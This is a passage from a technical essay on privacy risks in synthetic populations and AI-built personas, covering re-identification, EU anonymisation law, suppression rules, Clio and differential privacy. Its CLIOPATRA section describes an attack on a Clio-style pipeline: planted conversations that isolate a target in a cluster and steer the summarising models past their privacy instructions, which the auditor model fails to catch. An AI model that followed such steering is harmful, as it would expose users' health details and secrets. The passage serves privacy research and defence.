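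d'Entremont and colleagues tested search records that EU law obliges Google to share with rival search engines. They picked 98,501 people known to have attended events such as conferences, built profiles of them from public sources, and looked for their searches. Google checked the suspected matches. The team had correctly identified 0.094% of its targets, or about 93 people, at an average cost of three hours and €105 each. Location data gave agents more to work with. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026), an agent named 72% of the people whom it was possible to identify unambiguously, at an average of 17 minutes and $2.24 per attempt.

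For simulated people, the most important quantity is the share of profiles that have a real person behind them. Lermen and colleagues call this share π and give a formula for precision, the fraction of named answers that are correct:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR).

TPR is the share of profiles describing a real person that the attacker names correctly, and FMR is the share of those profiles that the attacker names wrongly. FPIR is the share of profiles describing no real person for which the attacker still names someone. Suppose these rates are 50%, 5% and 5%. If every profile describes a real person, 91% of the names the attacker gives are correct. That falls to 50% if one profile in ten describes a real person, and to 9% if one in a hundred does.

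An attacker can compensate for a low match rate by naming only the matches it is most confident in. In one test, Lermen and colleagues' attack still found 9% of the people who could be found, at 90% precision, when only one profile in 10,000 had a match. But when no profile has a match (π = 0), as in a population drawn purely from broad statistics, every name is wrong, however confident the attacker is.

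### The claim that there is no one to re-identify

Degli Esposti argues that there is "no one to re-identify" in Animarium, a synthetic population of Italian towns, because anonymisation has to break the link between a record and a person, whereas simulation never had such a link. Animarium's August 2026 version has 1.8 million simulated residents in 11 municipalities, and a larger September release has 4.4 million in 245.

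The argument assumes that published aggregates contain no personal data, that each resident is a random draw from a distribution, that the pipeline assigns addresses arbitrarily, and that names repeat too often to identify anybody.

A research centre of the European Commission has argued similarly about synthetic data in general, saying that attackers cannot identify the original records because those records "are simply no longer there". Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) reply in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* that a generator can memorize records and reproduce them.

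That reply is weak against the demographic core of Animarium. For Bologna, the model fits about 1,750 constraints from published tables, for a city of 390,098 residents. These are too few figures to identify individuals, and the pipeline draws each combination of age, sex, education and other attributes from a distribution. Errors in the result also suggest that the rows are not copies of real records. In most of the municipalities, more than a fifth of the married residents are not part of a married couple, and 2–3% of all residents are too young for the qualification they hold. The premise that each resident is a draw therefore holds at the level of a whole town. The difficulties come from what the pipeline adds to these draws.

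### The people who answered the survey

The 23 survey answers in each profile cover topics such as health, smoking, weight and trust in institutions. They come from a survey by Istat, the Italian statistical office. The pipeline takes them from a respondent of the same sex as the simulated person and, with few exceptions, of similar age and education. Degli Esposti acknowledges that the answers are real but gives two reasons for considering them safe.

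One reason is that the pipeline copies each respondent's answers into 25 to 84 simulated people on average, depending on the municipality, so no combination of answers belongs to one simulated person alone. Those averages exclude the smallest town, Castenaso, which has 16,357 simulated residents and 3,890 different sets of answers. Each set appears there about four times on average, and some almost certainly appear once. The 234 municipalities added in September average about 11,200 residents, which suggests two or three copies of each set in a typical municipality.

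Even 84 copies would not hide the respondent, because they all come from one person. When a data holder requires every published profile to cover at least 84 people, the protection comes from the other 83 real people who share it. The copies can also reveal the respondent's sex and broad age group, because the pipeline matches respondents on these attributes. In Modena, 99% of the answer sets appear only in simulated people of one sex, and 70% only in one broad age group.

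The other reason, which is a much better defence, is that Istat had already prepared the survey file for public use. Anyone can request the file, so an attacker who wants the respondents' answers can get them there, along with answers that Animarium leaves out. Only about one in a thousand of the region's residents took part in the survey, and the file gives no location more precise than the region. An attacker who knows somebody with the same weight and smoking habits usually couldn't tell whether that person took part. A colleague who knew that someone had taken part would have a better chance of identifying them, but could search the original file just as well.

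The real people who could be re-identified are the respondents, about 4,600 for the towns of Emilia-Romagna and 8,100 for Brescia in Lombardy. Animarium adds little to their risk, provided that Istat anonymised their data properly.

### The residents of a census section

The pipeline places each simulated resident in a census section, a small area with 66 to 175 people on average, depending on the municipality. For each section, Istat publishes 32 counts of residents by sex and five-year age class. The counts therefore average between two and six people, and many must be one. The pipeline follows them closely, so if it places an 80-year-old man in a section, a real man in his early eighties very probably lives there.

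Chance matches are common at this scale. Suppose a section has three real men aged 70 to 74, and the pipeline gives each of three simulated men a random age in that band. The chance that at least one simulated man is the same age as a particular real man is 1 − (4/5)³, or 49%.

None of this reveals more than Istat's own tables do, as with any agents built from public counts. The premise that aggregates contain no personal data therefore depends on how Istat protected the section counts before publishing them. Degli Esposti reports that when he added up the counts for all of Brescia's sections, all 32 totals matched the municipal register. Independent random errors in each section would almost never cancel out exactly. If Istat alters the section counts, it must use a method that preserves the totals, such as exchanging people between sections.

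An attacker probably couldn't reconstruct whole records for most sections from Istat's file. It has 138 columns for each section, or about one per resident in the three regions that the project uses, while the American attack had 16 independent counts per resident. Many of Istat's columns overlap, and some may not be counts. Even so, a count of one can describe a particular person, such as the only foreign resident over 65.

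The premise that simulated people are built from aggregate statistics is harder to defend for Parma. There the pipeline takes countries of citizenship from an extract of the municipal register that has one row for each of the 202,111 residents. The city publishes this extract as open data, but it consists of individual records. If a section of Parma has one Norwegian resident, the pipeline will tend to put a simulated Norwegian there. The public version of Animarium contains the country, section, sex and exact age, so a neighbour could easily think of the real person, but the simulated Norwegian's answers about health would come from someone else.

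### Names and addresses

The pipeline can also give each resident a name and a home address, which it picks at random from the registered street numbers in the section. Because the address is random, it reveals nothing about who lives there. The public release leaves out the street and number anyway and moves each resident to a random point in the section.

For names, Degli Esposti points to Castenaso, where 94.4% of the simulated residents share their full name with at least one other simulated resident. The pipeline combines 301 first names with 638 surnames, and the most common full names occur 17 times each. A full name is therefore a poor way to find one row in the file, but it might still belong to a real person. The lists come from real registers, with Italian first names from Modena and surnames from Florence, and a short list of common names makes it more likely that a simulated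 resident shares a name with a real one. Counting shared names within the simulated town does not measure this risk, because the people who might be harmed are real people outside the simulation.

The public release has no names, so the problem arises only in the research versions, which include a narrative format with a name, an address and a biography. The project's software produces at most 100 such records per request. This discourages casual copying, but the code is public, and anyone who rebuilds the population can remove the limit.

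The phrase "no one to re-identify" is an overstatement, since the survey respondents and the residents of small sections are real people. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the public release reveals very little that Istat and the municipalities had not already published. Only builders whose inputs are public can use that defence.

### What the law counts as anonymous

Data protection law in the EU and the UK applies to personal data and not to anonymous data. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation* (2026) explains that information is personal only if it relates to a person who is identified or identifiable. Data without a name is not necessarily anonymous. In *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026), researchers found that Icelandic was the rarest language in Google's data for Ireland and that the Icelandic queries were concentrated on particular dates. They concluded that a single Icelandic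 speaker had quite probably made them, and built a detailed profile of that person without learning who it was.

In 2014, European regulators set out three tests for such cases: whether someone can single out an individual in the data, link records about the same individual, or infer information about an individual. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted a draft revision on 7 July 2026. The draft renames the tests No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that pass all three are anonymous, while data that fail one need further analysis, because a record can be unique without giving anyone a way to find the person.

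Animarium's copied answers appear to fail the linkage test. For Modena, the pipeline used 4,617 respondents and produced 4,161 different sets of answers, so at least 3,705 respondents (80%) gave a set that no other respondent gave. Anyone with the survey file can match such a set to a single row. The further analysis would then have to establish who could name the person in that row. Istat may be able to, but someone who downloads the file most likely cannot.

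Whether data is personal can depend on who holds it, under a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court held that such data can be personal for the sender, who can trace the codes, but not for a recipient who realistically cannot. Under the EDPB's (2026) contextual approach, a data holder therefore assesses anonymity separately for each organisation involved, based on what that organisation is able to do. The data holder can also use a simplified approach, which is easier to apply but may treat data as personal when it legally is not.

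The judgment offers only partial relief to a company that simulates its customers. The company's clients may hold anonymous data, but the company still has the logs and all the duties that come with them. Building the simulation is itself a use of personal data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, quoted in Raab's *It does what it says on the tin* (2026), warns that making realistic synthetic data generally requires processing real data, and that data protection law covers this step if the real data are personal. Raab adds that the law does not apply when no personal data went into the generator, as with synthetic records made only from public descriptions of a dataset's columns. Such records don't reproduce even the distribution of a single attribute.

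The UK regulator considers data anonymous when the risk of identification is "sufficiently remote". It recommends imagining a motivated intruder, a competent person with reasonable resources who wants to identify someone. d'Entremont and colleagues ran such a test on Google's data and concluded that the risk was insignificant, since their result of 0.094% was below the 0.47% limit they had set in advance. They also note that €105 per match would not deter anyone. Their conclusion depends on the legal and technical controls that recipients of the data must accept, and those controls are absent when a builder puts a simulated population online for anyone to download.

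Ganev and De Cristofaro want regulators to test the generator, not just one file of its output, because customers can often request as many simulated people as they like. They propose using membership inference to test linkability and attribute inference to test for inferences. Their inference test follows the contribution view. They conclude that synthetic data without further protection should not count as anonymous.

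The legal definition of personal data may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes as a way to cut companies' compliance costs. It would amend the General Data Protection Regulation so that information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person. In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymised data, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The EU institutions will negotiate next, and until they finish, the current definition applies as the Court has interpreted it.

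### When the name is wrong

Most privacy measures count only correct identifications. d'Entremont and colleagues point out that incorrect identifications can also cause harm, but their risk figure leaves this harm out. It may be the more common harm for simulated people, because any match between a real person and a population that contains no real records is incorrect.

Agents readily name the wrong person. Wen and Li found that when the right person appeared in an agent's search results but the agent chose someone else, it named a specific, unrelated individual 82% of the time. If the interview was with a simulated critic of an employer, such a mistake could get a real employee fired.

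In Degli Esposti's example of a lifelike narrative record, Maria Bruni is 45, has a degree in medicine, works in health care and lives in the Cittadella district of Parma. The full record would also include her weight, her mental health score and how far she trusts the city council. If a doctor of that name and roughly that age works in Parma, a reader could easily think the profile describes her. She might find it hard to prove otherwise, because the answers come from a real survey and the neighbourhood's statistics are accurate.

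Once someone links the profile to the real Dr Bruni, it may become personal data. Under EU law, information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect, and it does not have to be true. An insurer that used the profile to assess her would be processing her personal data, even though the profile the builder released did not describe a real person.

Every profile on Animarium's website has a banner saying that the individual does not exist. As Degli Esposti himself remarks, the banner does not stay with the data when it is shared as a file, so people who see only the file get no warning. Wen and Li released neither their interviews nor the list of people behind them, partly because readers might mistake the invented answers for those people's views. Builders who want to publish can at least leave out the names. Animarium includes names only to make the records easier to read,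 so removing them takes no information away from a simulation and leaves much less to look up in a search engine.

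## Minimum group sizes, coarse tables and automatic redaction

Even if a simulated population contains no names, its builder must still protect the counts and descriptions used to create it. Most data holders do this with rules, such as publishing nothing about groups of fewer than ten people, rounding counts, or running software that removes anything resembling a name. These rules are easy to apply and explain, but none comes with a proof that it protects privacy, and an attacker who knows a rule can often get around it.

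### Subtracting one table from another

The most common rule is a minimum group size, which suppresses any count or summary covering fewer than a set number of people. Suppose an employer with a minimum of ten reports that 48 of its staff have a chronic illness. A second table, which leaves out staff who joined this month, shows 47. If only one person joined this month, that person has the illness. Even a minimum of 40 would have allowed both counts.

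Simulated staff built from the two tables contain the same information. If the employer matched the totals exactly, anyone could count 48 ill agents in one population and 47 in the other. If it drew the agents at random, a client would need about 1,700 agents (36 × 48) per real employee to tell the two counts apart reliably. Limiting the number of agents would therefore help.

Subtracting one total from another can also reveal a person's pay. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) describe a company that pays its six engineers €550,000 a year in total. An internal report lists the total pay of a five-person engineering team as €480,000, so the sixth engineer earns €70,000. The EDPB considers this a leak only to people who can obtain both figures. In another example, a line manager sees only the totals from a staff survey about company culture. If the whole team took part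 and nobody gave a score above three out of five, the manager knows that every member is critical, however large the team is.

There is little science behind the usual minimums. *10 is the safest number that there’s ever been* (Ritchie, 2022) explains the case for three. A count of one describes one person, and with a count of two, each person can subtract themselves and learn about the other. With three, nobody can do this unless two of them cooperate. Ritchie finds no statistical case for any higher number. A research laboratory at the UK's Office for National Statistics moved from three to ten in 2003, partly because of simulations that are now lost, and ten has since become the most popular choice. Secure research centres in the UK public sector use anything from three to thirty.

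In one of Ritchie's examples, an office publishes a table of all residents and a table of homeowners. These are the counts for rural areas:

| Age | Residents | Homeowners | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–54 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 55–59 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| 60–64 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 65 and over | 14 | 11 | 3 |

Every published count is at least 11, but together the tables show that exactly one person aged 50 to 54 doesn't own a home. The full tables also cover urban areas and totals, and the office would need a minimum of 35 to hide every count of one or two. Ritchie adds that for any table there is some other table that differs from it by a single person. To be sure that nobody could isolate a person by subtracting one table from another, an office would have to know every table that anyone will ever publish from the same data.

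A higher minimum can also make things worse. Suppose the office suppresses counts under five, so its education table hides the number of graduates aged 60 to 64 and leaves them out of the row total, which is shown as 36. The table of residents shows 40 people of that age, so anyone can subtract to find that four are graduates. With a minimum of three, the office would have published that count.

Ritchie ran thousands of simulations of tables like those of residents and homeowners. With 5,000 people and a minimum of three, subtraction uncovered no count below the minimum in 65% of cases. That share fell to 31% with a minimum of ten and 20% with a minimum of thirty, because a higher minimum leaves more counts to protect. If only counts of one and two need protecting, subtraction uncovered none in 65%, 65% and 78% of cases for the three minimums, so going from three to ten made no difference.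 Raising the minimum helped much more with 500 people, but at that size a minimum of thirty always suppressed at least half of the cells.

A count of one that someone uncovers this way isn't always harmful. It usually does harm only if the reader knows that a particular person is in the data, which the UK's Government Analysis Function calls response knowledge. Colleagues have it, since they know who works with them. People can also recognise themselves in a table, and may discover that they are the only person with some characteristic, according to *Frequency tables*, a chapter of sdcTools' handbook on disclosure control.

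### Rounding and swapping

Rounding counts does not always prevent subtraction. If the employer rounds to the nearest five, 48 becomes 50 and 47 becomes 45, so the tables still differ. Rounding to the nearest ten turns both into 50, but it turns 45 into 50 and 44 into 40. Wherever the boundaries lie, rounding to the nearest ten leaves a difference in one in ten pairs of consecutive counts. An employer that publishes many pairs of tables whose counts differ by one will therefore expose some of its new staff.

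Random rounding has no fixed cutoff between rounding down and rounding up. It might turn 47 into 45 three times out of five and into 50 twice out of five, which is correct on average. A client therefore learns little from a single pair of rounded counts, as long as the office draws each result once and reuses it. If it drew a new result for every request, a client could average many answers and get close to 47.

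Swapping, the main protection for the 2010 US census, changes the records before the tables are made, so subtracting one published count from another gives an exact count of slightly altered records. Swapping did not stop the Census Bureau's simulated attack from exposing people who were unlike their neighbours. The Bureau kept the share of swapped households secret, so users could not work out how much protection a given person had.

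### Coarse tables from the 1901 census

Raab, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, has proposed a rule for synthetic populations. The office coarsens every count in every table, small or large, and fits the synthetic population to the coarse tables. Nobody then has to search for pairs of tables that might reveal something by subtraction.

Raab tried this on the 1901 census of Scotland, using the records of 51,074 heads of household in Edinburgh. Raab removed ten records, leaving 51,064. Seven listed no family member over 15, because the parents had left their children with servants, and three belonged to fishers, an occupation too small to keep. Raab also merged other small categories, for instance by counting nine paupers as unemployed.

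Each record had eleven variables, including age band, marital status, occupation, number of rooms and whether the household had servants. There were 55 two-way tables, one for each pair of variables. Counts under ten appeared in 29 of these tables, in 243 of their 1,528 cells.

Raab raised every count to the next multiple of ten, so 0 to 9 became 10 and 10 to 19 became 20. This added about 220 people to the average table. Subtracting five from every cell brought the average total to within about 27 of the true figure. The table shows the effect on one row, which counts employers by their own working status.

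| | Other | Own means | Retired | Unemployed | Working | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 10 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 3,398 | 3 |
| Raised to a multiple of ten | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 3,400 | 10 |
| After subtracting five | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 3,395 | 5 |

Raab then used iterative proportional fitting to produce a joint distribution that matched the 55 coarse tables as closely as possible, and drew a synthetic population from it. The full joint table has just over 50 million cells, and the job took about 25 minutes on a modest laptop. The fit was acceptable even though the coarse tables no longer agree exactly with one another.

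Coarsening also means that an agent with a rare profile no longer shows that a real person has it, as it would if the tables were fitted exactly. In Raab's tables, the count of employers living on private means was one and the count of unemployed employers was zero, and both became five. Only impossible combinations, such as a child with a driving licence, stay at zero. The drawback is that the synthetic population includes a few people of a kind that did not exist in Edinburgh.

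To measure the distortion, Raab compared each table in the synthetic data with the original using a statistic called SpMSE:

SpMSE = (1/d) × sum over all cells of (s − y)² / ((s + y)/2)

Here y is the real count in a cell, s is the synthetic count, and d is the number of cells that can vary freely. The expected value is 1 if the fitted model is right and the real and synthetic counts differ only because of random sampling. In Raab's experience, an analyst's conclusions do not change substantially until the value exceeds 10.

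The 55 two-way tables had an average score of 1.3, and none scored above 10. The synthetic population was 64.0% married, compared with 64.4% in the census. Raab had not fitted any three-way tables, but none of those scored above 10 either. A few scored between 5 and 10, mostly ones involving sex and age, because the ages of female heads of household followed a different pattern. Models predicting which households had servants gave the same overall results with either dataset, although their confidence intervals overlapped by only 68% on average.

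These results come from a dataset of 51,064 people, where an error of about five in a cell matters little. In a table of the clinic's 100 patients by sex and five-year age band, nearly every count would be under ten, so coarsening would make almost all of them identical. Raab does not know how small a dataset can be before the method stops being useful.

Raab also leaves open whether a powerful algorithm could reverse the coarsening. Each published number stands for ten possible counts, so a table with p cells stands for 10ᵖ possible tables. But the true counts must add up to the same total in every table, and each variable appears in ten of the 55 tables. The six cells for employers shown above allow 55 possible values for the number of employers, while the two cells in the table of employers by sex allow only 19. An attacker could write every coarse count as a range, give all the ranges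 to a solver, and look for counts that have only one possible value, much as Liu and colleagues looked for households that must exist.

Recovering complete records this way looks unlikely because the 55 tables contain 2,120 counts, about one for every 24 people, far fewer than the attack on the 2010 census could use. Recovering a few small counts is more plausible. Raab recommends publishing the coarse tables so that users can see what the synthetic data preserve, but this would give an attacker the exact ranges. Raab has not yet measured the disclosure risk of the synthetic records and says that someone should. An office using the method would also have to make sure that nobody has published exact tables from the same data.

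### How Clio summarises chat logs

Builders who start from chat logs often want a description of what people do, and nobody can round a sentence to the nearest ten. The best-documented system for producing such descriptions is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude, and now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, write that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to rich text, so the system uses several layers of protection:

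1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted help with. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
2. Software groups answers with similar meanings into clusters.
3. The system drops any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private information.
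5. A model acting as auditor rates each description from 1 to 5, and the system removes those rated 1 or 2. A rating of 3 means that the text might narrow a person's identity down to a few thousand people.

Tamkin and colleagues tested these layers on 5,000 conversations, which the auditor rated at each stage. It gave a 1 or 2 to about 10% of the raw conversations and to about 1.5% of the answers from the first step. Almost all the cluster descriptions got a 5, and none got a 3 or lower. To check the auditor, they wrote 630 examples containing fictional private details and took 607 examples with no private details from real clusters. The auditor classified 98% of them correctly.

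These tests show that Clio removes most of what a language model recognises as private, but not whether an outsider could learn something about a particular person, because the auditor had only the text. The conversations were also ordinary, with no sign that anyone was trying to defeat the system.

Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, ran a similar passive test on a simpler pipeline. The test planted distinctive strings, such as made-up email addresses and phone numbers, in 3,000 synthetic conversations and looked for them in the published cluster summaries. When the summaries quoted example conversations, they leaked a planted string in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained one.

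No planted strings leaked when each cluster had to contain at least 25 conversations and software deleted email addresses, phone numbers and similar patterns. The number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. But one of the deletion patterns was made to match the planted strings, so the lack of leaks is close to the best result that redaction could achieve. Mehta calls the minimum a heuristic, not a formal guarantee, and notes that 25 conversations may not come from 25 people. Pattern matching also misses identifying descriptions that contain no name or number, such as a developer from a certain town who announced a start-up on a certain day.

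### Planted conversations

A minimum cluster size relies on the members of a cluster being real people. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) studies an outsider who can add conversations, as anyone with an account on a chat service can. If the added conversations resemble the target's, the clustering step will probably group them together. The cluster then reaches the minimum size, but the target is its only genuine member, so its description can reveal what the target wrote. The outsider also writes the added text to steer the models away from their instructions to leave out private details.

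The researchers attacked a copy of Clio on their own machines. They used a language model to write 100 medical chats in which a user mentions their age, gender, symptoms and disease. They ran the system once for each of these chats, and each run also included 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of the 47 possible diseases.

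A strong language model given only these facts guessed the right disease for 22% of the targets. When Claude models ran the copy of Clio, the attack found the disease for 34% of targets using simple text matching, and for 39% when another language model interpreted the cluster descriptions. When Alibaba's Qwen models ran it, the rates were 71% and 81%, probably in part because the developers had written Clio's prompts for Claude.

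The 34% includes lucky guesses, because the attacker guessed whenever it found no answer in the descriptions. A more cautious version of the attacker answered only when it found the disease in a matching description. With Claude models, it answered for 17 people (17% of the targets) and was right every time.

The attack was much less effective on larger collections of chats, because other people's chats made it harder to get the planted ones into the same cluster as the target's. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version of the attack succeeded on 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. It was still right whenever it answered. At 100,000 chats, an average over all users would make the system look safe, even though the attack fully exposed two of the 100 targets.

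In a separate experiment, the researchers wrote 100 chats in which a programmer gives the assistant a secret key of 24 random characters. The attack recovered the key from 56 of them. It could not have guessed a random key of that length, so the key must have come from the target's conversation. This was an easy case, since each chat asked the assistant to reproduce the key exactly.

Clio's auditor did not help. Across the four families of models in the study, the cautious attack produced 163 cluster descriptions that revealed a target's disease. The auditor gave none of them a rating of 1 or 2, and it gave 58% the top rating. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names and only common conditions. That was true, but reading the text is not enough, because a description of one person's illness can look just like a description of an illness that fifty people share.

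The study probably overstates how easily someone could attack the live service. The copy of Clio enforced a minimum number of chats, whereas Anthropic also requires a minimum number of accounts, so a real attacker would need many accounts. Anthropic also has staff who read the descriptions before sharing them. The researchers tested a version of the attack that disguises its results, which worked about as often with Claude models. But they measured only whether the descriptions still mentioned the target's age, gender or symptoms, and did not show the descriptions to human reviewers.

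When the researchers reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the risk but questioned whether anyone could carry it out in practice. The company said it was exploring measures such as better filtering of sensitive content and tighter restrictions on access. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that such measures will be enough without a formal guarantee.

### The 2026 pilot and audit

In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a pilot in which outside researchers studied real Claude conversations through the system. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each wrote their own questions for about 250,000 conversations from April and May. They received cluster descriptions and percentages, but no conversations. Anthropic then published these outputs and said it hopes to expand the programme.

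Anthropic also commissioned an audit. According to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London had two weeks, all the published clusters and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. It identified none, but it did link one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster description contained phrases peculiar to that software. Although the link did not point to any person, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially and make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording.

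Anthropic also describes the risk that readers could recover a suppressed count by subtraction. If it reports that 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% showed medium frustration, but suppresses the third count, readers can still infer that the one remaining conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic does not consider this a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group. That is reasonable for a fact as mild as frustration, but it would be less reasonable if the categories were diagnoses and a reader knew who was in the cluster.

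The audit is good evidence about an attacker who works only from the published clusters, since skilled people with strong AI tools looked for leaks and found none. It did not test conversations planted by an attacker, which Anthropic had excluded from the risks it asked the auditors to consider. Anthropic regards this attack as possible but far too difficult for the reward. The attacker would not know in advance the research question or the sampling period, which Anthropic publishes only after a study. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling, form a tight cluster, and pass both automated and human review.

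Sampling is the strongest of these obstacles. Suppose people had 100 million conversations with Claude during the sampling period and Anthropic drew 250,000 of them, or one in 400. The attacker would have to plant about 20,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample. Even then, the target's conversation would have only a 1 in 400 chance of being sampled. A target who discussed the same illness with Claude every day would be more likely to appear in the sample, but the attacker would still fail most of the time.

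Annamalai and colleagues object that opening the system to outsiders changes who might attack it. A researcher in the programme, or someone close to one, could know the questions and the timing in advance. The pilot's partnerships began in February and the conversations came from April and May, so someone could have known both before the conversations took place. Anthropic answers that researchers do not run queries themselves, and that it reviews each study's design and tests it on public chats first. These steps would catch a study whose questions were designed to expose people, but would not stop a researcher from planting conversations to exploit an innocent question.

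The objectors accept that an attacker might need to plant millions of conversations, but they cite Anthropic's report on misuse as evidence that malicious groups already operate at that scale. They also argue that an audit is most informative when it assumes an attacker stronger than the most likely one. On present evidence, an attack on a random Claude user through these releases is very unlikely to succeed. But this safety depends on the volume of traffic and the secrecy of the schedule, and a smaller company that copied the design would have much less of both.

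### Personas built from cluster summaries

A persona builder can have a language model write a character to match a cluster description such as "people in their fifties asking about side effects of heart medication". If the cluster has only one real member, the character will have that person's facts. The model also adds a job, a family and a manner of speaking, which makes it harder to see that the character is based on a single person.

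The finished text doesn't show how many people it came from, so the builder has to check the group's size before anyone writes the persona. Counting conversations is not enough, and neither is counting accounts if one person can easily open many. A shop could count only customers who have paid for an order, so adding a fake member would cost money. An employer or a clinic can count people it knows to be real.

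Small collections need this check most. A rival could easily script more visits than the 60 or so in each cluster of a small shop. The rival would need to know enough about a customer's habits to imitate them, and *CLIOPATRA* tested only chats, so its percentages are not estimates for shops. The trend with collection size still suggests that such a shop is far more exposed than a service with millions of users.

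Updating personas also recreates the subtraction problem in their text. If a persona for a small group mentions fertility treatment in June but not in May, and one customer joined the group in between, a client can guess that the topic came from that customer. Anthropic avoids this by drawing a separate random sample for each study, and says it would reassess the risk if it ran several studies on the same sample.

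Leakage would be easier to control with fixed categories than with free text. Annamalai and colleagues describe a system at OpenAI that sorts chats into predefined labels and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. They expect arbitrary details to be much harder to extract from labels, but they did not attack the system, and planted accounts could still help a group reach the minimum. Labels produce counts, which a builder can coarsen, as Raab did, before a language model sees them. However, the builder would lose unexpected patterns, which are the main reason to read chat logs.

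Anyone who needs free text and cannot verify the members of each group has to limit how much a single conversation can change the output, whoever else is in the cluster. *Urania* (2025) does this with differential privacy for a system like Clio.

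## Differential privacy: what it guarantees and what it does not

Minimum group sizes and coarse tables can fail when an attacker has a second table or can add records to the data. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, holds in both situations. The data holder randomizes each result to limit the effect of any one record, so nobody can tell whether a small difference came from a person's record or from the randomness.

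### Noise on a single count

Two datasets are neighbours if one contains a single record that the other lacks. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) is in S).

The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped, so adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0.1, that is a change of at most about 10%.

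Many procedures satisfy a looser version, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side, so the guarantee can fail in rare cases. Data holders keep δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the data, because a clinic that published one complete patient record at random would satisfy the looser version with δ of about 1/n.

The simplest procedure is the Laplace mechanism. The clinic has 30 patients with diabetes, and adding or removing one patient changes that count by at most one. The clinic adds a random number to the count, drawn from the Laplace distribution, which has density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|) and a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε. At ε = 1 it might publish 31.4, and the noise would exceed 3 in either direction 5% of the time.

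If Anna Berg is one of the 30, removing her record would centre the same noise on 29. For any published figure above 30, the density centred on 30 is exactly e^ε times the density centred on 29. Below 29 the ratio is reversed, and between 29 and 30 the densities differ by a smaller factor. The mechanism therefore satisfies the definition.

The amount of noise doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. A count of 30 million needs no more noise than the clinic's count of 30, so differential privacy reduces accuracy only slightly for large populations but greatly for small ones.

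### What ε allows an attacker to do

In the membership game, let S be the outputs that lead the attacker to answer "yes, this person was in the data". The definition then becomes a limit on the attack:

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate.

If an attacker accepts a 1% false alarm rate, ε = 1 allows them to detect at most 2.7% of members. This limit holds for every possible attack, including those not yet invented. For one noisy count, an attacker can reach it exactly. Someone who knows that 29 of the other patients have diabetes, and answers "yes" whenever the published figure exceeds 32.9, will raise a false alarm 1% of the time and detect Berg 2.7% of the time.

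At ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the formula sets no limit on the detection rate. Applying the same formula to "no" answers does give a limit, but that limit is above 99.99%.

Bayes' rule gives a similar limit on how much the published output can change an attacker's beliefs. Seeing the output can multiply the attacker's odds that someone is in the data by at most e^ε, where odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false.

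| ε | Standard deviation of the noise on one count | Most members detectable at 1% false alarms | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.7% | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 20% | 95% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.14 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |

A neighbour who thinks there is a 1% chance that Berg attends the clinic could become almost certain that she does after seeing an output with ε = 10. For a hidden attribute, such as her diagnosis, the general limit on the change in odds is a factor of e^(2ε), because changing a record amounts to removing one and adding another.

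These are upper limits, and most attacks stay well below them. But a single count published at ε = 10 has almost no protection, because rounding it to the nearest whole number recovers the true count more than 99% of the time.

### Any number of agents from one protected table

Post-processing, meaning any computation on a protected output that does not use the original data again, cannot weaken the guarantee. If a builder applies a function f to the clinic's noisy table, the result falls in a set S exactly when the table is one that f maps into S. The definition already limits how much one person's data can change the probability of getting such a table.

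A contractor can therefore fit a joint distribution to noisy tables, draw a billion simulated patients and have a language model write a biography for each one without increasing ε. A client who samples enough of these simulated patients will recover the figure of 31.4, and further sampling will not bring them closer to 30.

The guarantee holds only if the noisy tables are the contractor's sole source of information about the patients. This condition is easy to break by accident. The contractor might scale the noisy table to the clinic's exact totals, or leave cells empty because they are empty in the real data. Someone might generate ten populations and deliver the one closest to the real records. Each of these steps uses the original data again, so it needs its own noise and its own share of the privacy budget.

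### Many tables share one budget

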